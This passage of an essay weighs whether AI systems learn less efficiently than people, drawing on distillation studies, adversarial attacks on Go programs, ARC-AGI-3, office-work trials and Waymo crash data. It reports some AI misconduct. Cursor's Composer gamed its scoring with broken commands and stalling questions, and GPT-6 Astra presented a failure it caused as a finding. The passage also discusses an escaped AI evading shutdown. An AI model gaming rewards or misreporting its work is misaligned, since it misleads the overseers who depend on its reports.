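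But a distilled model may lose abilities that the usual tests don't measure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, found that students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on mathematics like that in their training. On harder mathematics, they did 2% to 16% worse than the model they had started from. Specialist teachers trained from the same model had lost even more, so the students may have inherited some of the loss. But a student still did worse than its starting model when its teacher was a larger model that was better at the hard problems.

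Combining skills was harder still. On tasks that needed two skills at once, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. One student improved at programming and at handling long documents, but stayed at about its original level on programming tasks that involved a lot of code.

The researchers eliminated the losses on harder mathematics by combining better teachers with broader training data. That favours the cost view, since a developer can buy both. It also means the developer has to know which abilities to protect.

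### What human culture does differently

People can't copy or average their brains, but they have long pooled what they learn. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares culture to a ratchet because people imitate one another closely enough to keep an improvement until somebody adds the next one. This lets them build up skills that no individual could have invented.

Culture filters knowledge as well as storing it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Someone who skipped a few steps would notice nothing wrong at first, because the poisoning can take years to show. People follow the full procedure because their elders did, often without knowing what it is for, and over generations this imitation has preserved a lesson that one person's trial and error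 would probably have missed.

Teachers also condense what they pass on. A student can learn in a year the calculus that took mathematicians decades to develop, because textbooks leave out most of the wrong turns. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, also copies all its bad habits. Distillation is closer to teaching because developers choose the questions, and Liang and colleagues kept those on which the student model could learn something from the specialist.

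One benefit of language being slow is that people stay different from one another. Communities try different methods, so if one is wrong, another may already have a better answer. Averaging what copies learn removes these differences. It also dilutes rare discoveries. If one copy in 10,000 finds a better method, a plain average applies only one ten-thousandth of that copy's change, whereas a person who makes a discovery can explain it to everyone. Developers can counter this dilution by giving successful attempts more weight. Human culture produces variety without anyone designing it, but developers have to build it in, as DeepMind did by keeping varied opponents in AlphaStar's league.

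AI systems can use both. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that culture has already filtered, and they can leave written notes for one another. Henrich also argues that large, well-connected populations keep and improve more complex skills than small, isolated ones. Other researchers dispute the archaeological evidence for this, but if he is right, millions of connected copies could benefit in the same way, provided they don't all think alike.

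### When more copies don't help

Learning a new skill can erase an old one. Ma and colleagues trained one model on instructions, then mathematics, then software. The model ended with 98% of the possible gain in following instructions but only 57% in mathematics, and its mathematics scores fell while it was learning software. To reduce this loss, developers can mix old material into the new training or use a frozen earlier copy of the model as a teacher, as Liang and colleagues did. Both remedies work best on skills that someone thought to test. A system that keeps learning from millions of users could lose a rarely used skill without anyone noticing for months.

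Slow feedback is a harder limit. If a skill takes ten successive rounds of trial and error to learn, and each round takes three months, learning it will take two and a half years. More copies can only test more ideas in each round.

Games also let many copies start from the same position, a quality that Patel calls being "grindable". In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he uses this idea to explain why AI has improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites than at programming. Whether an order went through is easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that all tried the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites instead, and Patel expects AI to do much of that building soon, but he sees no way to do the same for court cases or elections.

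### Whether AI already learns from its users

In 2025 Patel wrote that if AI could learn on the job as people do, there might be an intelligence explosion even without better algorithms, because one system would combine what all its copies learned across the economy. Mowshowitz discusses this claim in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel gave even odds of such learning by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that reinforcement learning could already work somewhat like human learning on the job. He said that AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each experience, but he considered these differences of degree.

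Leading companies mostly don't train their models this way yet. Patel says 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to serving users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the model. A model can learn within a session, but saving its whole working memory would be impractical. He calculates that this memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token for one model with 70 billion weights. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model.

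He suggests distillation as a way around this. After a long session, the model with what it has learned would act as the teacher, and the original model would be trained to make the same predictions without access to the session. This would need no verifier, but it could preserve a mistaken lesson as easily as a good one.

Some narrower products do learn from pooled use. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has a model called Tab that suggests edits and learns from which ones people accept. Patel says it handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the idea to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks. The company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks that the new version isn't worse, and releases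 it. The cycle takes about five hours. The *AI 2027* scenario described weekly and later daily updates of this general kind in an imagined 2027, although for a much broader system.

The measured gains are modest. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Even with that much data, each update needs a large batch because users' reactions are so noisy. Composer also learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model gave its tools an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems, but a deployed system that updates every few hours can bring a harmful change to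 all its users as quickly as an improvement.

Tab and Composer learn things that are useful to nearly everyone who programs. Patel says nobody has yet shown a model learning different things for different users in this way, because one user's sessions provide too little data. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. They are also preparing for longer tasks. Most users now react to a suggested edit within an hour. An agent that works alone for several hours will get feedback less often, but the feedback will be on finished work.

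## Where heavily trained skill breaks down

Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. If the deficit view is right, heavily trained systems should have serious ones. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Go.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns from self-play and chooses its moves by search. The version they attacked took more than 15,000 chip-days to train (a chip-day is one graphics chip running for a day). They estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move.

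The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, except that it always played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. An adversary with random weights would have lost nearly every game to the full program, so they first trained it against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones that searched more.

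The first weakness was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Finding this weakness took 20.4 chip-days, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary against the patched program.

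The new adversary exploits a worse weakness. In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time and loses all of it at once.

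The adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched version of KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched version, it won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

KataGo still lost most of its games with about 2,400 times as much search. Search probably helps so little because the network steers it away from the moves that would save the ring of stones.

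The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. DeepMind built AlphaStar's league to deal with this kind of rock-paper-scissors pattern. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such loops should become rarer in games like Go as players improve, but their result shows that one can persist at superhuman level.

The adversary that beat KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Wang and colleagues describe a separate attack, by Timbers and colleagues, that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions a move. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

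### Three attempts at a repair

A weakness like this should be easy to fix in Go, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and defending a ring is easy to explain to a novice. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses and then trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defenses. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from hand-built positions containing rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The improved KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then let that adversary practise against it, using 8% as much compute as the defense had, and the adversary's win rate rose to 92%.

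Another adversary beat this version without using a ring of stones. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then couldn't capture one back, because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the trap.

For the second defense, the researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had practised against, provided it was allowed some search. It remained vulnerable to new ones:

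| Defense | New attack | Games the attacker won | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Hand-built positions (May 2024 version) | A larger, longer ring | 56% | 65,536 | – |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the adversary from the last round | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
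| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by an adversary from outside the arms race | 81% | 512 | under 5% |

For the third defense, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, so it might have had trouble recognising a shape that loops across the board. The researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached professional level but still lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

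The successful rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences slight, and one ring is about as easy for them to defend as another. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had met, but much of that learning did not carry over to new kinds. This is the best evidence from any game for the deficit view. KataGo had seen a great many rings by the end, and it still lacked an idea that an amateur can pick up from a short explanation.

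The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, because no human champion has ever faced an opponent who could rehearse against an exact copy of the champion's brain. People might have odd weaknesses too if someone could test them that way. But this explains only KataGo's first defeats, and its failure to learn the general lesson from them is harder to explain.

Supporters of the cost view can point out that the defenses did some good. The adversary from outside the arms race beat KataGo much less often when KataGo searched more. But the attacks still took much less training than the programs they defeated. If a new attack takes only 5% to 26% as much training as the defended program, an attacker can keep up the race more easily than the defender can. The newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested, from May 2024, had practised on positions from two of their earlier attacks and still lost,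 though later versions might do better.

### Games that nobody has explained

KataGo was trained on only one game, but a language model trains on far more varied material, so more of what it learns might carry over to new tasks. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's puzzles, tests this with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. When the test came out in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1%.

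Six months later the position had changed completely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000, or 99.9% for about $19,000 with different supporting software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the cheaper setup the model kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the other, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms, it kept only the notes it had chosen to write for itself. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, including those for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

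| Model | Keeping only its notes | Keeping its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the right-hand column is probably the fairer comparison with them. The lower scores suggest that models are still not very good at deciding what to write down.

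The number of moves matters even more than the score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on how much experience a learner needs, and by that standard the model learned these games faster than people did. ARC Prize had expected AI to need substantially more exploration than people even when it won. It now says that once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

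ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so $19,000 would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. The cost view predicts this kind of inefficiency, since the model does the job at a price that developers can expect to bring down.

Preparation may explain part of the rise, as people who hold the deficit view can point out. Developers had six months and could practise on the games that ARC Prize has made public. But the scores came from other games, so any such practice carried over to games with different rules, whereas KataGo's practice often failed to carry over to a different ring. A more serious limitation, which ARC Prize acknowledges, is that the games have fixed goals and always respond the same way to the same action. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The next version of its benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether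 AI can come up with new ideas.

AI models did less well at Slay the Spire, a commercial deck-building strategy game. Epoch AI tested models on the game and on a sequel released this year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the original's normal difficulty and 17% at the hardest. It won 35% at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. The models know much less about the sequel, so their skill can't come only from having read about the older game. But top human players win about 95% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. Those players have practised a great deal, so the gap shows that the model is less skilled, though not necessarily that it learns more slowly.

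### A new employee's first assignment

Office work is less tidy than either kind of game. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, roughly the background a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Even so, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case.

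While running a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but it made a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even those two newer models fell short in November. But models have improved. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

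ORGWorld tests whether AI agents can handle changing responsibilities while following an organisation's rules during simulated nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that the newest models are almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He says important gaps remain but are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

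These failures only partly support the deficit view. Charts and research plans are familiar to a model that has read most of the internet, while the best models now solve nearly all of the ARC games, which were designed to be unfamiliar. The Epoch tasks do, however, lack a quick way to tell good work from bad. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. That fits the gap Kapoor and colleagues see between work that is easy to check and work that isn't.

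Supporters of the deficit view can still point out that developers have trained these models very heavily on problems with checkable answers, and that a person with that much practice at careful reasoning would probably notice that an experiment had failed because of its own settings. If so, too little of what the models learned from those problems has carried over to other work.

### How far training in one field helps in another

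Experiments with reinforcement learning give mixed results on whether skill carries over beyond the training problems. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on code also improved performance in mathematics, but the mathematics specialists in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' distillation study got worse at problems harder than those they trained on. Broader training data was part of the fix for the student models in that study, and *ProRL* also relied on varied problems. Tseng and colleagues name a lack of variety as one of the main problems with Go programs.

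*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

An invented example shows why that might happen. Suppose a trick raises a model's success rate by 20 percentage points in one environment and does nothing elsewhere, while a general habit, such as checking its work, raises it by 10 points everywhere. In 1,000 attempts at the first environment, the trick adds 200 successes and the habit adds 100, so training reinforces the trick more. If the developer divides the attempts equally among ten environments, the trick adds only 20 successes while the habit still adds 100, so training reinforces the habit more.

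This would support the cost view, because developers can buy variety. But one strategy that works everywhere is to find out what the grader rewards and do that, even if the developers wanted something else. Varied training could therefore help a model's bad habits generalize along with its skills. The prediction is recent, and the framework alone can't show how large either effect would be in a frontier model.

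Go could provide a cleaner test of the two views. Someone could train a program against a large population of very different opponents, then measure how much compute a new attack needs to beat it. If the attack needed about as much compute as training the program did, that would support the cost view, because broader practice would have closed the gaps. If an attack worked with 5% of that compute, the deficit view would look much stronger.

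Language models' scores on a new ARC test are most informative on the day it comes out, before developers can practise on anything similar. In March, models failed almost completely on release day. A high score on the first day of the next version would be hard to reconcile with the deficit view, but a repeat of this year's pattern would do little to settle the dispute. On office work, the cost view would be strengthened if models began to meet Epoch's standards after training only on other kinds of work. If they met those standards only after hundreds of examples of each task, the deficit view would be right about how they learn, even though they could then do the job.

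### Finding the weakness in time

A weakness in an AI system protects people only if someone finds it before they need it. KataGo still beats unprepared opponents, including the best players in the world. The attackers found the ring weakness by giving a specially built program up to about 2,000 chip-days of practice against an exact copy of KataGo. The 29 teams that learned to beat OpenAI Five did so within four days, but like the attackers, they could lose as often as they liked.

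Developers can search for weaknesses in their own models this way before releasing them. Other people may have no copy to practise on, for example if criminals are using a stolen model or a foreign government has built one in secret. A power company under attack from such a model can't make a few million attempts to find its weaknesses. Defenders could practise on a similar model and hope it has the same weaknesses, as several Go programs did.

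Brittleness is also dangerous in systems that people rely on for protection. An AI that screens software for malicious code might beat human reviewers on nearly every test and still miss one kind of attack every time. A criminal who could run a copy of the AI might find that kind of attack by trial and error, then use it on every company that bought the product.

The adversary in the Go experiments would be a fair model for the criminal's software. It learned slowly, from a great deal of practice, and it learned so little about Go in general that amateurs can beat it. It still beat KataGo more than 97% of the time, though it was the weaker program by any measure of general intelligence.

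## Self-driving cars and rare situations

Ordinary traffic produces odd situations all day, so it reveals a driverless car's weaknesses without anyone having to look for them. Companies in the United States must also report their cars' crashes to the government. Driving therefore offers an unusually good public record of how systems trained on a great deal of data handle rare situations.

### Twenty hours and 271 million miles

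In LeCun's example, a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours, which is about 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, about 450,000 times as far.

Comparing a teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons with the miles Waymo's cars have driven leaves out a lot. Teenagers have already spent 17 years learning how people and objects move, and after their lessons they still crash far more often than experienced drivers. Waymo's cars drove most of their miles after the company had decided they were ready to carry passengers, so those miles weren't lessons. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) is a better guide to how much the cars practiced, because it covers 6.1 million miles of self-driving with trained operators on board.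 That is still about 10,000 times the teenager's distance, and it excludes Waymo's simulated driving.

The number of drivers that share the lessons also matters. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,488 cars by late November. Divided among those cars, the 6.1 million miles come to about 1,360 per car, a little more than twice a teenager's total.

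### Ten thousand kinds of rare event

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event on the road, such as a sofa falling off a truck, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles. It will then meet a rare event of some kind every 10,000 miles on average.

Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would run into about one of these events a year. Nearly every one would be new to that driver, who would usually cope. For a fleet that has driven n miles, the share of kinds that it has never met is about

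e^(−n/100,000,000)

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare driving situation, and each occurs at random, on average once every 100 million miles. After 271.3 million miles, a fleet would still not have met about 6.6% of them, or 660 kinds. If it drove 4 million miles a week, it would meet about 26 of those for the first time in the next week.

The software is now fairly well prepared if it needs only one example of each kind, but it has barely started if it needs ten, because only about five of the 10,000 kinds will have turned up ten times. It will need fewer examples if one strange event teaches it something about others. A car can also get through many strange events without understanding them, by slowing down or stopping.

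### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly that deadly, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be

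e^(−1.09n/100,000,000)

A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Driving that far without one would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is at least as safe as people. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. RAND estimated that showing a fleet is 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

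The human benchmark has changed little since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. By the end of June, Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles, RAND's first figure, but that is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

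Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes far fewer miles to test how often a self-driving car causes them. People driving where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would support the same kind of claim.

### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published figures. The last column shows how far chance alone could have moved each result if the human figure is exact.

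| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data in the same areas, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They leave out freeways. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human figure to account for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

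*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found broadly similar results. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

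Some of the advantage comes from empty cars rather than good driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside to hurt. This explained about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars injured someone. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

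The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car that never does these things could have a much better average than people while being worse than an alert person in strange situations. Suppose that 90 of every 100 human crashes come from lapses in ordinary traffic and 10 from unusual events. A machine that avoids nine-tenths of the first group but has twice as many of the second would have

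9 + 20 = 29 crashes

or 71% fewer than people. Waymo's excellent average is therefore compatible with the deficit view. It does show that any weakness in rare situations has been too small, on the streets Waymo serves, to cancel the benefit of careful driving everywhere else.

### School buses, floods and dark traffic lights

The failures are more informative about generalization. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past such buses, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The recall was a software update, which Waymo had already finished installing on 17 November.

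The update may not have worked. On 6 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after the update. The update may still have helped, because the fleet was growing and people may have been watching more closely. According to The Machine Record's entry on the inquiry, Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and its recall filing reported no collisions. Still, a learner driver needs to hear the rule only once. If the inquiry confirms that the violations continued, the case will closely resemble KataGo's trouble with rings.

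Flooded roads were a different problem for the cars. In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. No one was hurt, according to Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026).

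Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day, so one car's mistake changed how 3,791 cars operated, whereas a teenager who drives into a flood teaches hardly anyone else. But according to NHTSA (2026), the interim fix consisted of tighter weather limits and updated maps, and a full remedy was still in development. The interim fix made the cars better at avoiding floods but did not improve their ability to judge water.

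Self-driving cars can also get stuck when many of them need remote help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo explained afterwards that its software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. However, the software sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind.

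New problems are still turning up after more than 270 million miles. On 30 November 2026, Rivers reported two more recalls covering all 4,488 cars. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

### Making rare events in a simulator

Simulation lets developers produce an event as often as they like, even if it happens only once in 100 million miles on the road. They can also repeat it with small changes, such as a faster truck or a wetter road.

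Researchers can use the same approach to test a car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulated test that creates dangerous situations from the mistakes human drivers make. The test adjusts how often each mistake happens until the mix of crashes resembles the real-world mix. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that doubling a mistake's frequency doubles the number of crashes it causes.

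*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills on the researchers' list. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known it handled badly.

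But a test built from common human mistakes won't include every strange event. Waymo announced in February 2026 that it was using a model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate scenes its cars had never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This helps with rare events that are easy to imagine, but a person or program still has to think of them. The simulated details also have to be accurate, because a car trained on badly simulated water may learn to handle floods incorrectly.

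### What the cars learned and what people arranged for them

Neural networks learn from data to recognise a cyclist and predict where the cyclist will go. The best evidence that self-driving cars do this kind of task well comes from intersections, where they must predict what several people will do at once. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found that over the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Sensors that cover every direction at once must have helped too, and crash counts can't show how much of the reduction came from the sensors and how much from learning.

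Waymo's success also comes partly from avoiding situations that its cars might handle badly. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The safety figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and the cities they cover get no appreciable snow. Remote staff can help when a car can't reliably identify what its sensors detect. A teenager who passes a driving test in Phoenix can set off for Denver in January without these restrictions or remote help.

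These arrangements are a sensible way to run a taxi service, but they mean that Waymo's record can't show how well its software would cope with the kind of situation the deficit view is about, such as driving on an unmapped mountain road.

Waymo's expansion is some evidence that what its cars learn in one city carries over to the next. The project began at Google in 2009 and took 11 years to reach its first public driverless service, in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to IIHS. By July 2026 anyone could hail a car in more than ten cities, and Waymo was preparing to start driverless trips for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It could not have expanded this quickly if every city had needed another decade of learning. The cost view predicts this sort of acceleration, although more money, more cars and friendlier regulators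 would also speed things up.

### Tesla's larger pile of data

Tesla has far more driving data than Waymo. Its customers have driven billions of miles using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes but needs a person to supervise it. If only the amount of data mattered, Tesla should have the better driverless service.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter and harder to judge. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a review of a petition alleging that the cars speed in school zones, estimates that the fleet had about 1,000 cars in October. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the allegation warranted a full investigation. Tesla's Cybercabs, its purpose-built driverless taxis, had eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Eight crashes would be a poor record over 100,000 miles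 and a good one over 10 million, but IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage.

The figures for supervised driving don't show how safe the software is on its own. Tesla promotes FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, but that figure measures the software and an attentive person together. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July, four of them fatal, but without the miles driven, we can't calculate a crash rate.

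The newsletter Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse, since crashes have grown faster than miles driven. But it also reports that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in a year. City driving is harder, so the crash rate could have risen even if the software had stayed the same or improved a little.

Even crash reports for driverless cars can reflect human control as well as software. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla report that classed the crash as a remote operator collision.

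Tesla's experience suggests that more miles of ordinary driving don't automatically produce a safe driverless car. The comparison with Waymo is imperfect, because Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo also uses lasers, radar and detailed maps. A billion miles of routine commuting may also improve a driverless car less than a much smaller number of well-chosen difficult cases.

### Succeeding every time and succeeding once

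Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice than a person does, but they now injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do. They are a good counterexample, at least on mapped city streets, to step 2 of the bare sceptical argument, which for driving would be that safe driving requires human-like efficiency in learning. Sceptics were right, however, that progress would be slow. The project is 17 years old and still serves only selected areas.

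Some of that delay comes from how reliable a taxi has to be. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September. If one ride in a thousand had ended in a crash, there would have been 51 crashes a day and the state would have shut the service down. A hacking program that failed 999 times in a thousand would still break into 51 companies if it attacked 51,000. Software far too unreliable to drive a taxi could therefore be good enough for a criminal, who wouldn't have to wait years for the last few failures to be fixed.

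Driving is a better guide to dangers that require an AI to avoid mistakes for a long time. An AI that escaped its developers' control would have to keep its computers running and either stay hidden or withstand people's attempts to shut it down. If it handled even one strange situation badly, it could be discovered. It would also lack much of what makes Waymo's service work, since nobody would map its surroundings in advance and it couldn't stop and ask the company for help, as a Waymo car can.

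## Dangerous abilities that data-hungry systems already have

According to step 2 of the bare sceptical argument, an AI cannot be dangerously competent unless it learns about as efficiently as a human. If so, today's data-hungry models should have no dangerous skills. This prediction can be checked, because governments, universities and AI companies now test models for several such skills.

### Hacking

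The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well frontier models can hack and publishes the results. One of its tests is a set of 95 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half.

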